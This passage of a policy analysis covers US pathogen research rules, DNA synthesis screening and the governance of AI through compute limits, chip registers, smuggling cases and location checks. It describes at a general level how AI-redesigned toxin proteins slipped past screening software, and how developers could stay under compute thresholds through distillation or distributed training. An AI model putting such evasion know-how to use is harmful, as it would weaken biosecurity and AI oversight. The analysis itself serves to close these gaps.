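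Earlier policies relied on lists, while the new definition covers any biological agent. Like the Convention's ban by purpose, it draws an unclear line, because a researcher must predict both what an experiment will produce and how badly society might suffer. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter rules found the wording vague. One of them, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, thought the policy could prove too loose or too strict in practice. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the broad categories would hamper the response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

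The policy gives two deadlines for the agencies' detailed guidance, 17 November 2026 in one passage and 16 January 2027 in another. Potentially dangerous projects remain suspended until both the guidance and the review board are in place.

### Checking an order instead of an idea

A biologist who needs a particular gene usually sends its sequence, the order of its chemical letters, to a company that makes the DNA. In 2002 scientists at Stony Brook in New York announced that they had made live poliovirus from its published sequence and commercially made DNA, without a sample of the virus. Turning DNA into a working virus takes considerable skill, but the experiment showed that a supplier could unknowingly help someone do it, or could refuse to make the DNA.

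*Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* describes how suppliers check both the order and the buyer. Software compares the ordered sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. When a customer opens an account, staff verify their identity, and they check shipping and payment details with each order. If the software flags a sequence, staff also ask who will use the DNA and why. A match lets the supplier question the customer before shipping that order, but it does not reveal intent, because vaccine laboratories order some of the same genes that an attacker might want.

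Companies began screening DNA orders voluntarily. In June 2006 *The Guardian* embarrassed the industry by having a short, harmless fragment of the smallpox genome delivered to a house in London. Three years later suppliers disagreed over how thorough screening should be. A German-led group wanted human experts to examine the matches that screening found, but falling DNA prices left less money to pay them. Two of the largest manufacturers proposed an automated comparison with a list of dangerous sequences. Epstein and colleagues report that this method was faster and cheaper but less comprehensive, and that its backers withdrew it within months, after criticism. In November 2009 five companies, including those two, founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members follow a common screening protocol.

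The government's 2010 guidance was also voluntary. In 2024 the White House made screening a condition of federal research funding, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, but the framework relied largely on suppliers to vouch for themselves. Trump's May 2025 order called for a stronger replacement, which the White House issued on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline. Scientists with federal life sciences grants will have to buy DNA from approved suppliers, which must use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. The health department will publish the list of approved suppliers, which must keep records for at least eight years, according to the CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

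NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that NIST will also test suppliers and screening software by simulating attempts to misuse them. The research rules lack this kind of verification. A tester can submit a trial order and see whether the supplier catches it, without entering a laboratory or reading a real customer's designs. Screening real orders still raises a secrecy problem, and *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* describes free, automated software that screens orders while keeping them private.

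### Proteins redesigned by AI

Screening software looks mainly for resemblance to known sequences, but AI design tools can propose proteins that may have the same function with a different sequence. In October 2025, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues from Microsoft and several DNA and screening organisations published a test of this weakness in *Science*. They used AI to produce more than 70,000 redesigned versions of 72 harmful proteins, entirely on computers, and ran them through four screening programs.

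Two of the programs detected the redesigned versions well, one had mixed results, and the fourth missed more than three-quarters of them. After the makers of three programs updated them, average detection reached 97% for the versions that computer predictions rated most likely to work. That figure is not directly comparable with the fourth program's miss rate, which covers all the versions. The team did not make any of the proteins, so the study does not show how many would have been harmful.

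The researchers gave the software makers time to fix the flaw before publishing, much as security specialists do with a zero-day. They left sensitive details out of the paper and placed them with a biosecurity organisation in Geneva that vets requests for access. The American advisory board lacked an arrangement like this in 2012. It was easier to set up here because a small group of companies needed the details, whereas the flu researchers wanted to inform laboratories around the world.

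The update restored much of the protection, but design tools are still improving. *Beyond sequence similarity* proposes screening for what a protein can do, regardless of its sequence, starting with toxins because they are the easiest case. The designers of the private screening system expect screening to prevent most people from obtaining credible pandemic agents for many years, but they also expect better protein design to gradually weaken it. Screening rules therefore become outdated, as the speed limits for exported computers did, though suppliers can update software much faster than officials could revise those limits.

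### Who has to screen

The November policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. NTI points out that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening, and that firms that screen must compete with those that don't. The biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*).

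In an open letter on 3 June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, leaders of American DNA manufacturers and others asked Congress to make screening and record-keeping mandatory (FAI, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026). A federal biotechnology commission, NSCEB (2026), counted 69 signatories. The signatories warned of "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers protecting the world from biological weapons would erode. Ossoff (2026), a Democratic senator, quoted this warning to the White House that month.

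The AI companies were asking for a rule that would mostly bind another industry, so the DNA manufacturers' support is better evidence that the rule is workable. However, Mehta and Hopkins (2026) warn in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that large suppliers can bear the costs more easily than small ones and could gain from the rule.

Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, had introduced a bill in January. It would require every supplier selling to American customers to screen, with audits and test orders, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. The House had its own bill, but by mid-November neither had become law. Bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and NTI wants a combined version enacted early in the next one. Other governments have made similarly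 uneven progress:

| Rule | Who would have to screen | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US policy of November 2026 | Suppliers to federally funded life scientists | Full effect in October 2027 |
| Cotton–Klobuchar bill | All suppliers selling to US customers | Not enacted |
| EU biotechnology proposal | All suppliers and makers in the EU, with fines of up to 5% of global revenue | Adoption expected in 2027 |
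| New Zealand gene technology bill | Suppliers, including those serving private customers | Stalled |
| UK guidance of 2024 | Nobody, as it is voluntary | In use |

China has no national screening policy, but Mehta and Hopkins report that some of its largest suppliers belong to the consortium and say they follow its standards. American buyers account for 30 to 40% of synthetic DNA purchases worldwide. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that a mandatory American rule could reduce the risk from about half of global orders, because foreign companies would have to comply to sell to those buyers. This would not require a treaty, since the American market is too large for most suppliers to give up.

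This influence depends on buyers continuing to need suppliers. Benchtop synthesisers let laboratories make DNA themselves instead of ordering it. The November policy moves the check into the machine. A synthesiser bought with federal money must refuse any job that a verified screening program has not authorised, except for limited offline use under NIST-approved conditions. Officials can oversee this while only a few manufacturers make the machines, and AI chips have a similarly concentrated supply chain. If many companies could build synthesisers, or laboratories could build their own, officials would again have to find out what each laboratory was doing.

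## Computing power as the thing to limit in AI

Since about 2020, researchers have proposed limiting AI through the chips that developers need to train large models, much as the DNA rules work through suppliers.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the top openly released models at about one terabyte, small enough for a portable drive, and a few chips can run a leading model. Training one may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips. A limit on training would therefore apply when a developer needs something scarce, and the thing to limit is computing power, or compute. The compute used in a training run is usually measured in total FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers.

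### Why chips are easier to control than models

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the case for governing AI through computing power. Large-scale training takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that can cost several billion dollars and uses a great deal of electricity, which gives outsiders something to detect. Whoever holds a chip can refuse to let others use it, and two people cannot use the same capacity at once. Officials can count chips and look up how fast they are. A few companies also dominate the supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces, and Nvidia designs more than 90% of the graphics chips in data centres.

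Data and algorithms have few of these advantages. Sastry and colleagues cite as a precedent the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict RSA, an encryption algorithm.

Limiting compute therefore addresses two of the six difficulties, free copies and few traces. It also avoids the problem of the unclear line, because an inspector would have to establish only how large a training run was, not what the developer intended the model for. The drawback, as with any wider ban, is that the limit also applies to large models that would do no harm.

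Governments could instead regulate how people use finished models. Sastry and colleagues expect them to do so, but argue that this would not be enough to address the worst risks, because copies can run on a small amount of hardware almost anywhere. Barnett adds that even a government that deleted a dangerous model could not prove it to others, because ordinary training leaves many copies of the weights.

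Compute is only a rough guide to danger. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that some specialised models, for example in military use, could pose major risks while using little compute.

### Thresholds in laws and draft agreements

A compute threshold is an amount of compute above which a rule applies. Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that most state bills still use its figure as their reference point. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the same threshold in California, New York and Illinois, with heavier duties for developers whose yearly revenue exceeds $500 million.

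Draft international agreements vary much more. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which give numbers. The strictest of those four is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The other three, also from 2025, are by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre.

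| Law or draft | Threshold in FLOP | What applies above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, lower tier | 10²³ | Technical documentation, copyright policy | In force |
| EU AI Act, upper tier | 10²⁵ | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | In force |
| California | 10²⁶ | Transparency and incident reports | In force |
| New York | 10²⁶ | Similar duties | From January 2027 |
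| Illinois | 10²⁶ | Similar duties, plus outside audits of large developers | From January 2027, many duties from 2028 |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² | Approval and monitoring | Draft |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | Ban | Draft |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | Ban | Draft |
| Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 10²⁵ | Licence | Draft |
| Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 10²⁷ | Ban | Draft |

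The laws use compute to pick out models that deserve closer scrutiny, but they do not stop anyone from training a model of any size. The Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* calls this use of compute a regulatory trigger. The drafts would instead ban training above a set amount of compute, and the amounts they set differ by a factor of a thousand. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because, they say, nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model.

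CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed three models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. The true numbers are probably higher, because many developers do not publish their training compute. Some capable models were well below both thresholds. Scher and colleagues cite estimates of about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that alarmed American companies in January 2025, and about 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B.

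### How long a training run takes

These totals are easier to judge as numbers of chips and days. The usual unit of comparison is the H100, an Nvidia AI chip that can in theory perform almost 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume that each one completes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second:

training time in seconds = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10¹⁴)

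| Training run | 16 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 18 days | 42 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 5 years | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 500 years | 290 days | 29 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 5,000 years | 8 years | 290 days |

Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. As the table shows, this limit makes sense for a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, because a cheat who stayed within it would need about five years to complete the smallest forbidden run. The limit is much less effective at enforcing the draft's lower threshold of 10²² FLOP, where runs begin to need approval, because 16 chips can pass it in under three weeks.

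### How quickly a threshold ages

A training run takes the same number of operations on a fast chip as on a slow one. Faster chips therefore don't make a compute threshold outdated the way they did the MTOPS limit on exported computers, which officials kept raising. But a compute threshold still becomes outdated as better algorithms and data let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations.

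Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. If a capability needs *C* FLOP today and the requirement falls by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years it needs

C ÷ gᵗ

If *C* is 10²⁶ and *g* is 3, the requirement falls to 10²⁴ after about 4.2 years. A capability that now takes 100,000 chips one month to produce would then take them about seven hours. After six years, 16 chips could produce it in about eight months.

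The threefold figure is the low end of Barnett's range of 3 to 60 times a year. At 60, the same hundredfold fall takes less than 14 months. The highest estimate compares later models with earlier ones that had already reached the same score, so it includes what developers gain by learning from existing models. Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, by itself cut the compute needed about sevenfold, or nearly two years of average progress.

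Extrapolating these rates down to a few chips may exaggerate the problem. Researchers led by Hans Gundlach at MIT reported in 2025 that most of the efficiency gains from 2012 to 2023 that they could explain came from methods whose advantage grows with the size of the training run, and that small models had improved much more slowly than the usual estimates imply. But their data end before developers widely used large reasoning models to teach small ones, which has helped small models a great deal.

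Better chips and stronger competition between companies make AI cheaper to use, but neither changes how many operations it takes to train a model. People easily confuse price with the amount of computation, as they did with DeepSeek-R1. It supposedly cost only $6 million, but CSIS notes that the full cost of the computing behind it seems to have been much higher.

Prices matter if a law refers to them. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and at least $100 million of compute to train. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, a 10²⁶ FLOP training run costs about $140 million. If the rent fell by a third, the same run would cost about $93 million and no longer meet the bill's cost threshold, even though the model would be just as capable.

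### Getting more from a smaller run

Developers can also stay below a threshold by building on existing models. In distillation, a small model is trained on the outputs of a larger one. In January 2025, DeepSeek trained an existing model with 32 billion weights on reasoning generated by its larger model R1. The small model then solved 72.6% of the problems in an American mathematics competition, compared with 47% when it was trained directly with R1's trial-and-error method.

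An early version of New York's law had a separate test for distilled models that cost at least $5 million in compute, but legislators dropped it. CSIS considers that decision sensible, because other techniques could produce small, powerful models that a rule about distillation would miss. California's definition, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), does not mention the compute that went into a teacher model.

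The California law deals better with post-training, which makes a general model more useful. It counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the 10²⁶ FLOP total, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting one large run into several small ones. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) estimates that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original run's compute. One per cent of a 10²⁶ run is 10²⁴, which 1,000 chips could complete in a month. Someone who starts from published weights therefore skips nearly all the computation that a compute limit is meant to catch. Scher and colleagues try to prevent this with a separate ban on post-training above 10²³ FLOP.

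A developer can also spend more compute when people use the model. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and a user can have a model try many times and keep the best result. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a capability needing 10²⁶ FLOP of training might need only 10²⁴ if the model did more of this work at the time of use. These figures are illustrative, but the gap in the law is real, since no existing threshold counts compute at the time of use. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes estimating capability from a weighted sum of the logarithms of training compute and compute at the time of use. A regulator can add up training compute once, but compute at the time of use depends on what each user does.

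Training happens once, but a developer that substitutes extra reasoning for some of it needs more computing power for every answer, so serving millions of people this way would take a large data centre. Barnett notes that if dangerous amounts of reasoning also need that many chips, they may be possible only at sites that inspectors already monitor. A government that wanted the answer to one question, such as how to break into a particular network, might need far fewer chips.

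### Spreading a run over many sites

Distributed training undermines limits on the size of a training site, though it does not reduce the compute a model needs. In ordinary training, the chips share their results after every step and need extremely fast connections, so developers put them in one place. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their results, so an ordinary internet connection is enough. Google researchers led by Zachary Charles reported in 2025 that one such method, DiLoCo, kept working predictably as models grew.

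The largest public attempts to train a model across distant sites are still far below the legal thresholds. In late 2024, Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion weights at sites on three continents. In March 2026, a group led by Joel Lidin reported training one with 72 billion weights over the internet, on about 1.1 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, which gives about 6 × 10²² FLOP for the first model and 5 × 10²³ for the second. The second run used about half the computation of the smallest run that Scher and colleagues would ban, and about a two-hundredth of the American states' threshold.

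Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that sites with about 5,000 chips each could carry out a large training run together. Twenty such sites would have 100,000 chips, enough to complete 10²⁶ FLOP in a month if the connections between sites caused no delay. The 16-chip limit has the same weakness. Five groups of 16 chips, again assuming no delay, could finish a 10²⁴ FLOP run in about a year, with chips worth about $2.5 million at 2025 prices.

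A limit on total FLOP would in principle cover a training run split across several sites, whereas the MTOPS limit missed clusters. But inspectors would have to find the sites and show that they were working together. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored sites, which would restrict the size of the model each could hold, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. He concedes that a competent adversary might disguise the traffic.

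### When lowering the threshold helps

Supporters of compute limits reply that governments can change the threshold. The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would let the parties adjust its thresholds after it took effect. The EU's AI Office can already place a model in the upper tier even if its training used less than 10²⁵ FLOP. California is less flexible, because only the legislature can update its definition, though from January 2027 a state department must recommend each year whether to do so.

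Whether a compute threshold has to rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. California's law is supposed to cover the most advanced models, so its threshold will probably have to rise as developers build larger ones. A ban on a particular dangerous capability would need a falling threshold, because the capability takes less compute each year. Each reduction would bring more companies and laboratories under the rule, and Koopmanschap and Barten argue that the smaller sites would also be harder to find. Barnett expects compute limits to become unworkable if a single consumer graphics chip is ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

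The other reply is that the most advanced models may still need the most compute. The largest developers benefit from efficiency gains too, and a company that can train last year's model with a third of the compute can use the other two-thirds to build a better one. This is a good argument for laws that require reports and safety tests, because the first developer to reach a new capability is likely to be above the threshold. It is a weaker argument for a ban, because a capability stays dangerous after the frontier has moved on, and smaller developers may soon match it. If matching it means cutting the compute a hundredfold, that would take between about one and four years by the estimates above. If someone publishes or steals the weights, smaller developers don't need a large training run.

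Governments could try to slow the efficiency gains themselves. Researchers need chips to test new methods, so a limit on compute might also slow the research that makes the limit less effective. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimated the computing used to develop the methods behind leading open models and found that about half of those methods could have been developed with no more than eight H100s. A compute limit alone would therefore not prevent much of this progress.

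Scher and colleagues would also ban research that makes general AI models more capable. This would slow the rate at which the threshold becomes outdated, but inspectors would again be trying to limit knowledge, where the line between allowed and banned work is unclear and violations leave few traces. The inspectors' main advantage would be that few people can do this research, probably thousands or tens of thousands worldwide, so governments could interview them and notice if many disappeared into a secret programme. Barnett warns that monitoring researchers would be far less effective once AI systems could do the research.

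## Counting AI chips and finding hidden data centres

Enforcing a limit on compute requires knowing where the chips are. Chips are much harder to copy than software, but they are easier to detect only at large sites. A data centre with 10,000 chips needs cooling equipment that a satellite can photograph, but a hundred chips fit in a shipping container. To find small sites, governments would have to rely on records of who bought each chip. The United States has been trying to keep chips from Chinese buyers since 2022, but many chips have still reached them.

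### From lithography machine to server

Production starts with lithography, in which a machine projects the chip's pattern onto a silicon wafer. The most advanced chips need ASML's machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light. Fabricating the processors, usually in a TSMC factory, takes several months and involves repeating this step and hundreds of others.

An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply it with data quickly enough. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make this memory at scale. A factory then mounts the processor and its memory side by side on a shared base, a step called packaging. Koopmanschap and Barten report that TSMC dominates packaging too, and that no alternative has comparable scale or yield.

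After packaging, the chips spread out quickly. Server makers typically put eight of them in a machine weighing about 130 kilograms, and sell the machines to cloud companies, universities and resellers in many countries. Counting chips as they leave the factory is therefore much easier than tracking them afterwards.

### How a chip register would work

In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a directory of chip owners. Under such a scheme, the factory would give every finished chip an ID and report it to the directory. Each seller would report the next owner, and the final owner would declare where the chip was installed. Owners would also have to account for broken chips, since otherwise they could report a working chip as scrap and sell it.

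Inspectors could check the factory's figures against its suppliers' records. An H100 uses five working stacks of memory, for example, so a factory that bought memory for many more chips than it reported would have to explain the difference. UN inspectors in Iraq similarly compared imports of growth medium with what hospitals needed.

Inspectors would not have to examine every chip at a data centre. If a fraction *f* of the declared chips is missing and they look for *n* chips chosen at random, the chance that they discover at least one gap is about

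1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the declared chips are missing, inspectors who check a sample of 300 have a 95% chance of discovering it, whether the owner declared 50,000 chips or 500,000. Smaller losses are harder to detect. Scher and colleagues would leave at most 16 chips unmonitored. To have a 95% chance of discovering that 16 chips were missing from a site with 100,000, inspectors would have to check nearly a fifth of the site's chips.

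Koopmanschap and Barten expect that tracking chips from the factory would be enough to control new production, since governments could halt the few factories involved if tracking failed. But a register with accurate serial numbers can still list the wrong owners. In 2024 it emerged that TSMC had been making processors for a Chinese customer that passed them to Huawei, which American rules barred TSMC from supplying. TSMC knew how many processors it had made but didn't know who they were for. The research institute CSIS later reported, citing government officials, that Huawei had obtained more than two million this way.

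The register would also start late, because factories have already produced 20.2 million advanced AI chips, according to Koopmanschap and Barten's figures. The owners of those chips would have to declare them when an agreement took effect.

### What Chinese factories change

China has its own production line, which the companies that an American register would rely on do not control. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes Huawei's AI processors without ASML's most advanced machines. It uses an older type of machine and exposes each wafer more times, which is slower and ruins more chips. Chinese companies are also trying to make their own high-bandwidth memory, because the United States restricted its sale to China in December 2024.

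Export controls can delay this production but provide no count of the chips produced. A joint register would need inspectors, or at least trusted instruments, inside Chinese factories. SMIC also makes Huawei's phone processors, so an inspector counting AI chips could learn about other products too. The same problem applied to the aircraft factories that Britain did not want inspected between the world wars.

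Koopmanschap and Barten expect hidden data centres to become a problem sooner than secret chip factories, because at any given threshold a data centre is easier to hide than the factory that supplies it. They judge that nobody can currently make leading AI chips in a hidden plant, because such a plant would be too large and complex to hide. If a dangerous model one day needs only a few simpler chips, a smaller plant might be enough.

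Restricting exports may also speed up Chinese production. India built the Param supercomputer after Washington delayed the sale of a second Cray, and Huawei has a much larger home market than India's engineers had. If China no longer needed foreign chips, it would have less to lose from refusing a chip register.

### Smuggling since 2022

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department stopped exports of the fastest AI chips to China. The rule was based partly on how quickly a chip could exchange data with other chips, so Nvidia designed the H800, an H100 with slower connections, for Chinese customers. The department banned exports of the H800 a year later. By then Chinese companies had legally bought large numbers of them, and DeepSeek used H800s to train the model behind R1.

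In 2025 Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The wide range suggests that no one knows much about where exported chips go. A data centre with 140,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about three weeks, though smuggled chips are usually scattered among many buyers.

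The largest criminal case became public in March 2026. Federal prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro Computer, including one of its founders, but did not charge the company. The indictment alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 as a front for customers in China. Servers worth at least $510 million allegedly went to China in unmarked boxes within a few weeks in the spring of 2025. The accused allegedly set out thousands of dummy servers where the real ones should have been to satisfy auditors.

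If the allegation is true, the auditors found the right number of boxes in the right warehouse. Commerce officials who visited exported supercomputers in the 1990s also relied mainly on looking at the machine and its serial number. An inspector today could have each chip generate an attestation, a cryptographically signed statement of its identity, which a dummy could not produce.

In another case, the Justice Department announced on 8 December 2025 that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in connection with a scheme to export at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. Workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. On the day of the announcement, Donald Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell H200s to approved customers in China.

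Legal sales of AI chips to China may now exceed smuggling. The Commerce Department licensed 879,868 chips for Chinese companies, out of 3.4 million requested, according to records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November 2026 (Inquisitr, *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China*, 2026). That is more than six times the middle estimate for smuggling in 2024, although it is unclear how many of the licensed chips arrived. A government that approves sales on this scale has not committed to keeping the chips out, so smuggling alone is a poor measure of whether a firm limit could work.

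Enforcement became a bigger political issue late in 2026. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department restricted seven Asian firms while federal investigators examined whether chips had been illegally rerouted. According to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026), Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", but maintained that Nvidia had complied with the rules.

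Chinese developers can also rent chips abroad. In Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cites reports of Chinese developers remotely using American chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Every chip could be at its registered location while Chinese developers used it from elsewhere.

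### Checking location by timed signals

A chip's owner can report a false address, so a location check relies on the time a signal takes to reach the chip and return. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored inside it and sends back. Because only that chip has the key, a computer closer to the server cannot answer in its place. The server measures how long the exchange took, and because no signal can travel faster than light, that time limits how far away the chip can be.

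Light in optical fibre covers about 200,000 kilometres a second, and the signal has to go both ways:

maximum distance = 200,000 km/s × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a chip answers a server within 10 milliseconds, it is within about 1,000 kilometres of that server. A circle of that radius around Singapore contains no part of mainland China. A server in Bangkok would have to demand a quicker answer to rule out China, because part of southern China is within 1,000 kilometres. Several servers can narrow the area, since the chip must lie within all their circles. Signals travel about 50% faster through air or space than through fibre, so a cautious inspector would use a radius of 1,500 kilometres for a 10-millisecond reply.

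Delays can only make a chip seem further away than it is, so a quick reply proves that the chip is near, but a slow one might come from a distant chip or from a busy network. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University puts the accuracy of these checks at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is good enough to distinguish Malaysia from China but not to identify a building.

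Verifying a chip's location also does not show who is using it or what it is calculating. The method fails if someone extracts the secret key, because another device could then respond in the chip's place.

Chips that don't respond are a harder problem. Some will be switched off, broken or behind a strict firewall. If 1% of a million exported chips were unresponsive for innocent reasons at any time, investigators would have those 10,000 chips to look into as well as any that had been smuggled. They would still need to send people to sites, but would have a much better idea of which ones.

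Nvidia already has a tool of this kind, Fleet Intelligence. It uses signal delays and server data to judge whether chips are at authorised sites, and covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). That is about 0.5% of the world's advanced AI chips. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would make the tool compulsory for "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). It gave no start date, according to Voltgrid News.

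### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. His bill would have required exported AI chips to have location verification within 180 days. Later versions gave the government more time and exporters more choice. One is the text that Republican congressman Bill Huizenga offered for the House defence bill in June 2026 (Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*).

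Huizenga's text gives the Commerce Department 210 days to recommend methods and a year to issue a final rule. Exported data-centre chips would then need a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has diverted them illegally. A timed location check would qualify, as would regular audits or inventories at the customer's site, or periodic statements from a reliable company that it can account for all its chips. Judging by the March indictment, these methods seem to vary widely in quality, since an audit that counts boxes could miss dummy servers.

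The text would also allow, but not require, the department to record the location and current user of every exported chip and make companies supply the information. Such a record would come close to a chip register. The department could also choose whether to impose a duty to report chips that fail a check. It could waive any of the requirements if they put American companies at too great a disadvantage, provided it gave Congress 30 days' notice.

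The act would exempt chips inside the United States, so other governments would learn nothing from it about American holdings. It would be an export control that the US government checks for itself, like the limits on supercomputer speed. A treaty would need a register covering both sides, which would give each side a list of the other's most important data centres.

Nvidia's main public objection has been to remote control of its chips. In August 2025 it argued that back doors and "kill switches", which disable a chip remotely, would give hackers a way in and damage trust in American technology. Huizenga's text largely avoids this objection because it does not direct the department to require kill switches or changes to a chip's hardware. Nvidia could still lose sales. Customers may dislike reporting to Washington, and China's internet regulator had already summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over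 alleged tracking and shutdown functions in a chip made for the Chinese market, though Nvidia denied that the chip had any.

Nvidia seems to have considered location checks practical. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the company had been privately demonstrating software that could estimate a chip's location and that customers could choose to install. A year later, Nvidia announced that some customers would have to install it. It is therefore hard to argue that the basic method is infeasible, though a tool that cooperative customers install is easier to build than one that resists a determined smuggler.

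By December 2026 the act was one of three export bills that congressional leaders had agreed to attach to the annual defence bill. Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) named the same three in July, when they were due to go into the Senate's version. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, summarises their terms:

| Bill | Main terms |
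|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | No sales of chips of Nvidia's Blackwell class to China for at least 18 months; limits on renting advanced chips abroad; 30 days for Congress to block licences for other advanced chips |
| Chip Security Act | Location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported AI chips |
| MATCH Act | Limits on selling and servicing chip-making machines; 150 days for allied governments to adopt similar controls |

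The bills complement one another, because a register is less useful if China can rent the chips or make its own. Scott gave the last approval needed on 3 December, shortly before the hearing with Huang, and Faisal reports that leaders expected to publish the defence bill within days. Both houses would then have to pass it and Trump would have to sign it. In August, Semafor had reported that the White House opposed the three bills. The Chinese government also objected, calling the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

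### Looking for undeclared data centres

Even a perfect register of new chips would leave millions of older ones to find. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: stopping violations at monitored sites, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding existing undeclared chips. They conclude that the search for undeclared chips will fail first as dangerous models need less compute, and that the eight draft schemes they compared focus less on this search than on stopping violations at monitored sites.

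Koopmanschap and Barten start from data by Epoch AI, which could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million were in China, and the rest belonged to smaller or unknown owners. They think that further work could trace many of these, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. But Epoch AI had identified where just 15% of the chips were located, though it was looking only for large data centres.

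A data centre's most distinctive feature from the outside is its cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten find that sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which use roughly 10 megawatts, are mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them. Such a site fits in a building of 2,000 square metres but needs cooling equipment normally found on far larger buildings. Sites quickly become harder to recognise as they get smaller. The last column of the table uses the same assumptions as the earlier estimates of training time.

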